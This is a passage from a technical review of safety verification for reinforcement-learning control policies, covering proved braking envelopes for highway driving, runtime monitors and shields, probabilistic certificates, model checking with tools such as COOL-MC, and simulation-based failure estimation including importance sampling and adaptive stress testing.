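Prebet and colleagues then applied the method to a more realistic task, a neural network driving on a highway, in a case study for the ABZ 2025 conference. Their model has two cars in one straight lane. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, so the proof covers sudden full braking. The car driven by the network reacts at least once every T seconds, and its brakes always deliver a guaranteed minimum but not always their maximum.

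If the policy's car is behind, the invariant requires that both cars could brake to a stop without touching. With v as its own speed and w as the front car's, this means

distance > L + v²/(2b) − w²/(2m),

where L is the length of a car, b the braking that the policy's car can rely on, and m the strongest braking of the front car. For example, let both cars drive at 20 m/s, with L = 5 m, b = 4 m/s² and m = 5 m/s². The distance, measured between the same points on both cars, must then exceed 15 m. Braking is always allowed there. With a reaction time of one second, holding the speed requires more than 35 m, and accelerating at 5 m/s² requires about 66 m.

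The team proved that a car obeying the envelope never collides, whether it drives behind the other car or ahead of it. KeYmaera X checked each of the two main proofs in about 15 seconds, not counting the time people spent writing them.

Before checking a network, the team found that the simulator, highway-env, did not match the written specification. In the specification, the action "brake" slows the car down. In the supplied configuration, it only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s speeds up toward the new target of 15 m/s when the policy brakes. The proof did not apply to the supplied networks, so the team trained its own with actions that set the acceleration directly.

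NCubeV did not prove either of the two new networks safe. It returned a representative input for each unsafe region, and the team ran simulations from these inputs to see which led to crashes. In the default simulation, the front car follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard model of traffic flow in which hard braking is rare. In the other, the front car makes an emergency stop.

| | First network | Second network |
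|---|---|---|
| Cars covered by the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time to list all unsafe regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found, default front car | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

An unsafe region contains states in which the network's action breaks the envelope. Breaking the envelope does not necessarily lead to a crash, but the first network could have avoided all 538 crashes with the default front car by braking.

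The team also tested the first network, which had performed flawlessly in its usual simulation, from 1,000 random starts inside the invariant. In each run, the front car made an emergency stop, and the network's car had only its guaranteed minimum braking. The network crashed in 996 runs. This test was much harsher than the network's training, in which front cars rarely braked hard and full braking power was always available. But the network could have avoided every crash, at least in the model, because all runs started inside the invariant.

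The team trained the second network differently, starting four fifths of the runs inside the invariant and giving each surrounding car a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in every control round. The network was smaller, with two layers of 16 units, and the brakes of the car it controlled always delivered 5 m/s². It completed 1,000 runs behind a braking car without a crash, but simulations from the unsafe regions produced thousands of crashes. Its higher crash counts do not show that it is worse than the first network, because its check covered more cars and the simulations started from different inputs.

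The simulator caused a few of the crashes. In 181 cases with the default front car and 40 with the braking one, the second network's car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. The simulator moves cars in small time steps, and these crashes disappeared when the steps were shorter. Almost all of the crashes that the network caused remained.

### The same rule as a monitor or a shield

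The proved envelope can also be used to correct the actions of a network that fails the check. Prebet and colleagues compared two ways to do this for the first network. A runtime monitor in the style of VeriPhy replaces any forbidden action with braking. A shield based on Justified Speculative Control instead picks the allowed action that the network scores highest, so it may hold the speed where the monitor would brake.

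In the test that had produced 996 crashes, neither version crashed in 1,000 runs, and both raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47. With the default front car, the shield also had no crashes and matched the best reward. The envelope seems not to have reduced performance much in this case study.

These results depend on a Python version of the monitor, without the verified compilation that VeriPhy normally provides. The team also widened the range of speeds the shield accepts, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the original range, which would have switched the shield off.

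### When only a probability can be proved

Sensor noise can make it impossible to prove that a policy never fails, because an unlikely series of readings may lead to a failure. For such cases, Zhi and colleagues use a certificate B with different conditions. B is never negative and is at least 1 at every forbidden state. From any other state, its expected value after the next step is no higher than its current value. The chance of ever reaching a forbidden state from s₀ is then at most B(s₀).

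The same rule applies to gambling. Someone who starts with 2 cents and only plays games that do not favour the player has at most a 2% chance of ever having a dollar. The gambler's money is a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average.

The team tested both kinds of certificate on CartPole, a pendulum, a cart on a spring (Tora) and a small nonlinear system called B1. They added uniform random noise to every state variable the policy observes and first tried to prove that no failure can occur.

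| System | Largest noise with a full proof | Next noise level tested | Failed runs in simulation at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | ±0.01 | ±0.03 | 207 |
| Pendulum | none | ±0.01 | 675 |
| Tora | ±0.02 | ±0.04 | 1,113 |
| B1 | ±0.1 | ±0.2 | 43 |

For CartPole and Tora, the ordinary certificate failed at the noise level in the second column, although no simulated run failed. The proof succeeded with a weaker condition, which requires the machine to stay on the safe side of the certificate only after two consecutive steps there, instead of after every step.

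At higher noise levels, the team computed probabilities instead. Over unlimited time, the guaranteed chance of staying safe fell towards zero. This often reflects the real risk rather than a weakness of the method. A machine that takes ten steps per second, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each, has a 42% chance of getting through a day without failing and practically no chance of getting through a month.

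Zhi and colleagues therefore also give bounds for a limited number of steps T. If the expected value of B rises by at most c per step, and B is at least 1 at forbidden states, the chance of staying safe for T steps is at least 1 − B(s₀) − cT. With B(s₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, this guarantees at least a 94% chance of staying safe for 500 steps, but it gives no guarantee for 10,000 steps.

The paper also reports upper bounds on the probability of staying safe, which would show that a policy has at least a certain level of danger. Over unlimited time, however, the printed conditions for these bounds contradict each other. The certificate must increase on average at every step from a state that is not forbidden, yet be smaller at forbidden states than at starting states. The second condition means that the certificate is largest at a safe state, and it cannot increase from there. This may be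 a misprint, and it does not affect the lower bounds. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) develops other conditions for upper bounds over a limited time.

A policy can have a high probability of completing a task that ends, even with no time limit. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) verifies that, with probability at least ρ, a policy reaches a goal before it enters a forbidden state. The usual certificate is a function that is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at forbidden states. At ρ = 99.9999%, it must rise from 1 to a million, and such a steep function requires an extremely fine grid. The paper uses the function's logarithm, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. With this and tighter bounds on how fast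 the networks' outputs can change, the method consistently verified probabilities as high as 99.9999%. The guarantee still assumes that the noise follows the stated distribution.

Other work extends the certificates to richer requirements in temporal logic. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of meeting these requirements, but uses polynomials instead of neural networks for both policies and certificates. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), Abate, Contro and colleagues prove that, with a suitable reward, the value function of a policy that meets the requirement with probability 1 contains a valid certificate. Reinforcement learning already estimates this function, which gives the expected discounted reward from each state. Engineers would still have to check the certificate, because they do not know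 beforehand whether the policy meets the requirement. The experiments cover only small grid worlds with finitely many states.

### What limits these proofs

Training and checking one learned certificate took from under four minutes to almost an hour for the four systems of Zhi and colleagues, which have only two to four state variables. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reports difficulties as certificates, policies or the number of state variables grow. A failed search for a certificate also does not prove that a policy is unsafe, because a safe policy may have no certificate of the kind sought. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) describes its own certificates, and most others for random systems, as incomplete in this sense.

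Two recent approaches make verification easier by proving less. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) replaces certainty with a statistical guarantee that, at a chosen confidence level, the probability of a run breaking the safety rule is below a given bound. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) verifies a certificate only for a fixed backup policy. Any other policy may then drive as long as its predicted next state stays inside the certified set; otherwise the backup takes over. The main policy can therefore be any size, but the backup is verified on a neural approximation of the dynamics, so the proof covers the backup under the real dynamics only if the approximation error is small enough.

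Envelopes shift work from computers to people, who must find the rule and prove it. This is practical where control theory already has a solution, as for car following or aircraft separation. Checking the network afterwards can still take exponential time. The largest networks that NCubeV had verified by 2024 have 270 ReLU units, in a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. For an intruder in level flight, the advice was safe after two of eight possible previous advisories. After each of the other six, NCubeV found between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions. In one of them, the network issues an advisory to climb and then one to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the intruder may also climb or descend, there are counterexamples in the two cases that were safe for level flight.

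Invariants can also be too cautious, because they must hold under the worst behaviour the model allows. In the highway example, a car following 12 m behind another at 20 m/s is outside the invariant, so a policy that starts there has no guarantee, even though many people drive this way for years without a crash.

This matters most when other drivers change lanes. If a car cuts in 12 m ahead, the policy's car is outside the invariant even though the policy made no error. The single-lane proof excludes this case, as well as curves, junctions and pedestrians. The network check with up to five cars also assumes that each further car ahead is faster than the one behind it. The proofs therefore cover an arbitrarily long trip only if these assumptions hold throughout.

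## Failure probabilities calculated from a model

When a policy can fail, engineers can use probabilistic model checking to calculate how often it does. The method uses a model that lists the possible states and the probability of each transition between them. Unlike the violation rate, the result accounts for how often the machine reaches each state. It is also exact for the model, apart from small numerical errors, whereas a probabilistic barrier certificate gives only a bound.

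### Turning a policy into equations

A Markov decision process does not specify which action to take in each state. Once engineers fix the policy, each state s has one action π(s), and only chance determines the next state. The result is a Markov chain in which the probability of moving from s to s′ is P(s, π(s), s′).

Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state from s. It is 1 if s is forbidden, and 0 if no sequence of transitions leads from s to a forbidden state. For every other state,

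x(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The risk in a state is therefore the average risk of the next states, weighted by their probabilities. Each state contributes one linear equation.

For example, suppose a car-following policy produces a chain with the states "far", "near", "collision" and "finished". From far, the car gets near with probability 0.1 and otherwise finishes its trip safely. From near, it collides with probability 0.02 and otherwise returns to far. The equations are

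x(far) = 0.1 · x(near) and x(near) = 0.02 + 0.98 · x(far).

Substituting the second into the first gives x(far) = 0.002/0.902, or about 0.0022, and x(near) is about 0.0222. A car that starts far away collides on about one trip in 450.

Engineers write such queries in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds a probability operator P to the temporal operators. The query P=? [◇ collision] returns the probability that the car eventually collides. The query P<0.001 [◇ collision] checks whether that probability is below 0.001, and here it is not. The query P=? [¬near U finished] returns the probability that the car finishes without ever getting near, which is 0.9 from far.

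A query can also have a time limit. Starting from far, the collision probability is 0.002 within two steps and 0.002196 within four, so about 90% of the risk comes from the first approach.

Some requirements depend on what happened earlier. Calculating the chance that the car gets near twice requires two versions of the state "far" in the model, one for before the car has first been near and one for after. For requirements in linear temporal logic, tools add this history to the chain by combining it with an automaton that tracks progress towards meeting or breaking the requirement. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original, which rules out exact checks for systems with many state variables or long horizons.

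### Finding the transitions that raise the risk

The equations give a failure probability for every state, so engineers can rank transitions by how much they raise that probability. The step from far to near raises it tenfold, from 0.0022 to 0.0222, so the step counts as unsafe even though about 98% of the cars that get near never collide. The step from near to collision raises the probability even more, but that step is the failure itself, so a ranking is more useful for repairs if it leaves out such final steps.

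A large increase may come from the lead driver braking rather than from a mistake by the policy. To find the policy's mistakes, engineers have to compare the actions available in the same state. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) defines the importance of a state as the most that the choice of action there can change the probability of staying safe, assuming the best possible actions afterwards.

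Suppose the policy in the example brakes gently in the near state, but braking hard would lower the collision probability at that step from 0.02 to 0.005. If the car always brakes hard, its total collision probability from the near state is about 0.0056. If it brakes gently once and hard from then on, the total is about 0.0205. The importance of the near state is the difference, about 0.015. The importance of the far state is zero if the car has only one action there.

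The method uses this ranking to decide where to run the network. It first treats the policy as unknown and calculates the probability of staying safe under the best and the worst possible actions. If the requirement is a 99% chance of staying safe, far passes without running the network, because even a car that always brakes gently has a 99.78% chance. From near, the chance is between 97.8% and 99.4%, so the method has to run the network there, and near fails because the network brakes gently.

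After each round, the program holds the actions it has observed fixed and recalculates the ranking. If the policy acts unsafely in one state, the states leading to it become more important, so the known unsafe region grows backwards from the hazard. For very large models, the program can group similar states and test only some of each group, but it may then miss unsafe states.

### COOL-MC and the states a policy can reach

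A complete model of a task can be too large to check. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that builds only the part that the trained policy can reach. The user describes the environment in the PRISM modelling language, in which one line of the example would read roughly

s=far → 0.1:(s′=near) + 0.9:(s′=finished).

COOL-MC runs the policy network on the initial state, adds to its model the states that the chosen action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of failure. The network can have any size or structure because COOL-MC only runs it and does not compute bounds on its output.

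The team tested the tool on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Task | States in the full model | States the policy can reach | Result | Time to build the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | 18% chance of falling into the water | 0.25 s |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | No chance of running out of fuel | 4.8 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 471 steps to a collision on average | 52 min |
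| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 546 steps to a collision on average | 65 min |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | None, the check failed | 110 min |

In the collision task, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles. Runs end only with a collision, so the average time to collision is more informative than the probability of ever colliding. On the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory with the full model (119 million transitions) but could check the policy's chain (29 million).

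The number of states hardly fell, because the policy does not control the obstacles. The chain contains every combination of positions for the agent and the two obstacles. That is 10⁶ states on a 10 × 10 grid and would be 10¹² on a 100 × 100 grid.

On the frozen lake, the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The trained policy's 18% chance of falling in is close to the minimum for any policy on the standard 4 × 4 lake, which is 3/17, or 17.6%. A failure probability is easier to interpret next to this minimum, which Storm can calculate if the full model is small enough.

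COOL-MC can also check the effect of an imprecise sensor. In the taxi task, the team assumed that the fuel gauge could not distinguish between levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the tool allowed every action that the policy would choose at any of the three, and calculated the best and worst possible results.

### Policies that choose actions at random

Many training methods produce a policy that assigns a probability to each action and then picks one at random. The original COOL-MC handled such a policy by always taking the most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action that the policy might choose. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the chain has the transition probabilities

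P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over the actions. For example, if the car in near brakes gently 70% of the time and hard 30% of the time, its collision probability at that step is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.0155.

The calculated probability of failure can depend heavily on whether the policy samples its actions or always takes the most likely one. In a simplified version of the Atari game *Crazy Climber*, the policy never collides if it always takes the most likely action, but is certain to collide if it samples actions from its probabilities. The collision is certain because the query has no time limit, so even a very unlikely mistake eventually happens. A query with a time limit would give the probability of a collision within that time. A team that switches off the randomness for deployment should use the result for the most likely actions.

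In a small collision task, the two methods agreed on an 84% chance of a collision in fewer than 100 steps. With only the most likely actions, the chain had 625 states, which equals the number of ways to place two obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid. This suggests the agent stays in one cell. With all actions, the chain had 15,625 states, and the calculation took 22 minutes instead of 1.5 seconds.

Both versions require a finite number of states and actions, and a policy that uses only its current observation. Neither works without changes for a policy that remembers earlier observations or can return any acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s².

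### Bounds when the state is continuous

Distances and speeds can take infinitely many values, so a tool cannot give each combination its own state. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, a method that groups states into boxes and calculates an upper bound on the failure probability for each box of starting states.

The random element in the tests is a fault, with probability 0.2 at each step, that makes the machine carry out an action twice. For a single starting state, seven steps allow 2⁷ = 128 patterns of faults, and the failure probability is the total probability of the patterns that end in failure. For example, if the patterns that end in failure are those with faults in both of the first two steps, the failure probability is 0.2², or 4%.

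For a whole box of starting states, MOSAIC works as follows:

1. It bounds the network's output and splits the box into pieces in which the policy always chooses the same action.
2. For each piece, it calculates a box that contains every state the machine can reach in one step, with and without the fault.
3. It repeats this for the new boxes until it reaches the time limit or a box that contains a forbidden state.
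4. It calculates the highest failure probability that any sequence of pieces can produce.

MOSAIC uses the highest probability because the machine could be in any of the pieces. If the machine never fails from one half of a starting box but fails with probability 4% from the other half, the bound for the whole box is 4%. Splitting the box could lower the bound for the safe half to zero, so the tool splits starting boxes with high bounds and recalculates the bounds.

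A bound of zero proves that no pattern of faults causes a failure within the time limit. A high bound may reflect real danger or only over-approximation.

Bacci and Parker tested policies with three layers of 64 units. For a pendulum, MOSAIC proved an upper bound of zero on the failure probability for part of the starting region, and 50 rounds of splitting revealed further safe areas. For CartPole, the bound was close to zero in large parts of the region. The pendulum model reached about 225,000 boxes and took roughly 50 minutes. The CartPole model had up to 75,000 boxes and took about 30 minutes.

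These results cover only seven steps, or 0.14 seconds at CartPole's usual rate of 50 actions per second. The fault model also treats faults as independent, so the probability of seven in a row is about one in 78,000. A jammed motor could repeat the same fault at every step, which would make such a sequence far more likely.

Changing how the policy is trained can make the calculation easier. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into cells, then train the network on cells instead of exact states. Every state in a cell then has the same action probabilities, which the verifier can find just by running the network. They report tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method.

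### A risk model built from simulated runs

For a robot that navigates with lidar, engineers usually have no list of states and transition probabilities. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) estimated a much smaller Markov chain from simulated runs. They trained a policy to drive a TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi to a goal past fixed and moving obstacles, and reduced each situation to one of five risk levels. The first four depend on the distance to the nearest obstacle (more than 3 m, 2 to 3 m, 1 to 2 m, and less than 1 m), and the fifth is a crash.

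The team ran the policy in the Gazebo simulator and counted how often the robot moved from one risk level to another. For example, if the robot was 1 to 2 m from an obstacle in 1,000 steps, and was less than 1 m away on the next step in 50 of those cases, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.05. A second small chain ends the mission with probability 1/L at every step, where L is the average mission length. The team then used a model checker to calculate the probability that a mission ends without a crash, and the probability that a robot still completes its mission after reaching the highest risk level short of a crash.

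The results changed little after about 300 runs, so the team used 300 for its later experiments. When the team added more noise to the sensor readings, both probabilities fell roughly in line with the mission success rate, but a third measure, which the paper calls resilience, improved. Resilience measures how closely the robot keeps to a low-risk route in successful missions only, so runs that end in a crash don't lower it. Engineers could easily misread it if they looked at it alone.

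The small chain makes the calculation easy but leaves out important information. A robot 1.5 m from a wall may be driving towards it or away from it, and the chain assigns the same risk to both. The fixed chance that a mission ends at each step is also unrealistic. If missions last 100 steps on average, the model implies that 37% of them last longer than 100 steps and 1% end after the first step.

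The team did not calculate confidence intervals, although the paper cites a method for it. Even 300 runs without a crash would be compatible with a crash probability of about 1% per run. The team also set up a real TurtleBot3 in a laboratory, but the paper gives no separate results for it, so it is unclear how well the calculated probabilities match the real robot's behavior.

### Weighting proofs by where the robot starts

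A later study from the same group, *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), combines reachability analysis with an operational profile, which describes how often each situation occurs in use. The study applies this method to a BlueROV2, a small underwater robot that has to dock in a cage without hitting it.

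The method divides the possible starting states into regions C₁, C₂ and so on. The failure probability is then

Σ G(Cᵢ) · (1 − Pr(safe from Cᵢ)),

where G(Cᵢ) is the probability that a mission starts in region Cᵢ. If a reachability tool proves that a region is safe, its term is zero. If the computed set touches the cage, the region counts as unsafe, even if the robot might dock successfully.

For example, suppose 70% of missions start in front of the cage, 25% start to its left and 5% start behind it. If the tool proves safety for the first two regions, the failure probability is at most 5%. If the current shifts so that 20% of missions start behind the cage, the bound rises to 20%, even though the policy and the proofs are the same.

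The team used a faster version of the reachability tool POLAR. The original approximates every ReLU with a polynomial, while the new version does this only for units that can switch between active and inactive. This change reduced the average time per calculation from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds and tightened the computed sets. The tighter sets matter because the original tool classified almost every starting region as unsafe.

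The assessment used 500 starting states based on data from a real water tank. As expected, it gave a lower reliability estimate than ordinary simulated runs, because it allows for errors in the observed position and counts undecided regions as unsafe. The policy was unreliable by both methods. The paper attributes this to the training, which rewarded fast docking but took no account of safety.

Because the team tested only a sample of starting states, the result is an estimate, not a proven upper bound. According to the paper, the method also requires a complete model of the robot's motion and surroundings, and larger problems remain difficult.

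The team also tested the policy on the real robot in the tank, but only from starting points that the tool had classified as safe. The paper shows a successful docking in which the region computed for the robot's next move never touched the cage. This is encouraging, but tests from only these starting points do not test the failure probability.

### How errors in the model change the result

A calculated probability can look more certain than it is. If the chance of a collision from near is really 0.04 instead of 0.02, the risk from far roughly doubles, from 0.0022 to 0.0044. If the chance of getting near is also 0.2 instead of 0.1, the risk rises to 0.0099, about four and a half times the original result.

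Errors of this size are likely when the probabilities come from few observations. Suppose engineers observed the car in the near state 100 times and saw two collisions. The estimate is 0.02, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0024 to 0.07, which gives a risk from the far state of between about 0.03% and 0.8%. Calculating the risk at both ends of the interval shows how uncertain the single figure of 0.22% is.

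The definition of the states can also cause errors. In 90% of its visits to the "near" state, the car might close in slowly, with a collision probability of 0.001, and in the other 10% it might close in quickly, with a probability of 0.191. The average collision probability is then 0.02. In denser traffic, where the car closes in quickly in 20% of visits, the average rises to 0.039. No single probability for "near" is right in both kinds of traffic, so the model should include the closing speed.

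A policy can also do well in a model by relying on patterns that may not hold in reality. COOL-MC's recent applications are outside robotics, including bridge maintenance in *COOL-MC* (2026) and sepsis treatment in Gross (2026), *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*. The sepsis model was built from about 17,000 patient records, and the trained policy reached the highest survival probability possible in that model. But Gross found that the policy relied mainly on previous doses rather than the patient's changing condition, and warns that such a policy may fail on patients outside the data.

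Engineers can vary the probabilities in a model to see how much the calculated failure probability changes, but this does not reveal events that the model leaves out, such as a car cutting in from another lane.

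## Failure searches and estimates from simulated runs

Engineers can use a simulator to include cut-ins, sensor noise and dense traffic that they could never list as states and transitions. They run the policy many times and record which runs break the safety property. This gives them examples of failures and, under some conditions, an estimate of how often failures occur.

### What runs without a failure can show

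If a policy fails each simulated run with probability p, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability when no run fails. Ten thousand runs without a failure give a bound of about 3 in 10,000, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million. If one of the n runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

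Estimating a failure rate p takes more runs than bounding it. To estimate p to within 30% of its value with 90% confidence, engineers need about 30/p runs, enough to see roughly 30 failures. If p is one in a million, they need about 30 million runs.

Even small failure rates matter for vehicles that operate for thousands of hours. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a car whose driving policy fails in hazardous situations at a rate of 10⁻⁵. In the worst case, the car has a more than 3% chance of an accident within 9,100 hours. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, the chance is well below 1%. The paper notes that demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁶ for a policy alone may be very hard, and applies the figure to the policy together with a safety monitor.

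The 3/n bound holds only if the policy stays the same across all n runs. If a team retrains the policy after a failure, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different network. The runs must also be independent. A thousand ten-second clips from one drive share the same weather and much of the same traffic, so they provide far less evidence than a thousand separate drives.

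The hardest condition to meet is that the simulator must generate each type of scenario as often as it occurs in the intended use. If one real trip in 500 involves a cyclist at night and the simulator has no cyclists, 3 million runs without a failure provide no evidence about those trips.

### Importance sampling

Most ordinary runs contain nothing dangerous, so simulating them is largely wasted effort. Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the simulator. The estimate from n runs is

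P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run.

For example, suppose the lead driver brakes hard on one trip in 1,000, and the policy crashes on 4% of those trips and on no others. The true crash rate is 4 in 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary runs would contain 0.4 crashes on average. If the simulated driver brakes hard in half of the runs instead, 10,000 runs contain about 200 crashes, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weights add up to about 0.4, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate. Without the weights, the estimate would be 2%, 500 times too high.

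The estimate is right on average only if q(x) is above zero for every scenario that can end in a failure. Making some of these scenarios extremely rare in the simulator is nearly as bad. Suppose the simulator raises the lead driver's chance of braking at each of 50 time steps from 10% to 50%. Runs with no braking make up 0.5% of ordinary runs but only about one in 10¹⁵ of the simulated ones. If the policy sometimes drifts into a car that drives steadily, the simulated runs will practically never include that failure, and the estimate will be too low without any warning.

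Samplers that learn where failures occur face the same risk. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) simulates a following car that starts in states from which it could stop in time by braking at 8 m/s², but brakes at only 3 m/s². The car crashed in 0.845% of 100 million ordinary runs, and a statistical model learned a failure region near the edge of the set of starting states. In a second test, with a quadrotor, the learned region left out some of the failures, so a sampler that drew only from that region would have missed them.

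### Simulated traffic that creates dangerous situations

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. The surrounding cars normally behave like drivers in recorded traffic. A neural network determines when one of them should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and with what probability. Because the network changes only a few decisions per run, it largely avoids the extreme weights that came from changing the probability at every step in the braking example.

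The team trained this network with reinforcement learning. Rare events were a problem here too, because nothing relevant happens in most training steps. The team therefore kept only the critical states, those from which a crash could soon follow, and joined them together. This removed 99.78% of the steps for a 400 m drive on a two-lane highway. The reward penalises crashes that have large weights, because these make the estimate least reliable.

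The table shows how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Simulated drive | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 25 km, three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

In the 400 m test, the car crashed in 0.321% of runs with trained traffic, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. The reported rates imply about 37 crashes in the 234 million ordinary runs and about 10,000 in the 3.15 million runs with trained traffic. Thirty-seven crashes are enough to confirm the overall rate, but too few to confirm the rate of each type of crash precisely.

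When the team collected training data with the network it was training, instead of a fixed one, the number of crashes rose during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. Testing in ordinary traffic on these tracks was calculated to need 25 million and 21 million tests, which is too many to run. All of these results cover moving vehicles and road layout, but not conditions such as weather.

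A test generator that has learned the weaknesses of one driving system may miss those of another. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, therefore train a network to predict failures of a substitute system, then correct the network with results from the system under test. They draw each test from ordinary traffic with probability ε, and otherwise from the ordinary situations where the network predicts a high chance of failure.

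Every situation therefore keeps at least ε times its ordinary probability, so no weight can exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, a failure that the network doesn't predict still occurs at least a tenth as often as in ordinary traffic. The paper states that this rule covers all failure states with probability one, but this guarantee requires an unlimited number of tests.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. For a collision, it could work like this:

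1. Run 1,000 random scenarios and record the smallest gap to another car in each.
2. Find the gap that separates the worst 10% of runs from the rest, for example 8 m.
3. Make small random changes to the scenarios of these 100 runs and simulate them again. Reject a change if the gap is no longer below 8 m, and accept changes that make a scenario less likely only some of the time. Continue until there are 1,000 runs that represent all runs with a gap below 8 m.
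4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new runs until at least 10% of them end in a collision.

The collision probability is the product of the conditional probabilities, such as

P(gap < 8 m) · P(gap < 4 m | gap < 8 m) · … · P(collision | gap < 0.5 m).

If each of six factors is 10%, their product is one in a million, and the method needs fewer than 6,000 runs. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains the trade-off in choosing thresholds. A very strict threshold makes each stage a rare-event problem of its own, while a lenient one requires many stages.

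Runs that descend from the same scenario resemble each other, so 6,000 of them contain less information than 6,000 independent runs. The method can also discard a type of failure early. If the policy often follows other vehicles closely but safely, those runs may fill the worst 10% and push out the rare collision with a truck that cuts in from a comfortable distance. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for systems that can fail in several separate ways.

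For driving systems, the scenario distribution can come from recorded traffic. The industry review *From Research to Practice* (2026) recommends one such method for rare but realistic situations.

### Adaptive stress testing

A team that wants to repair a policy may care less about the exact failure rate than about how the policy is most likely to fail. Adaptive stress testing uses a second learner to find out. This learner controls the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise and other drivers, and tries to make the policy fail in the most probable way. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the goal as the sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, … that maximises

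p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · …

among all sequences that end in a failure, where sₜ is the state at step t.

The learner's reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability, so adding rewards is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The learner also receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise, it receives a penalty proportional to the distance by which the policy avoided the failure, so a near miss is penalized less than a harmless run.

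Suppose the policy crashes after either one emergency stop, which has a probability of one in a million, or four moderate braking manoeuvres, which each have a probability of 1 in 20. The four manoeuvres together have a probability of 1 in 160,000, so the learner should prefer them. Without this preference for likely disturbances, the search would be too easy because, as Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment.

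The simulator can remain a black box as long as the learner can set its random seeds. The team used this method to test prototypes of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. They found near mid-air collisions in both two-aircraft and three-aircraft encounters and reported them to the developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, to find encounters in which only the new system fails. Comparing a policy before and after retraining in the same way could show whether retraining introduced new faults.

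*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that a deep reinforcement learning algorithm finds more likely failures than the original tree search, and does so more efficiently. Neither is guaranteed to find the most likely failure. The total probability of failure also includes every path to a failure, not only the one found. In the braking example, the same four manoeuvres at slightly different times form another path.

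### A search for failures in a commercial truck planner

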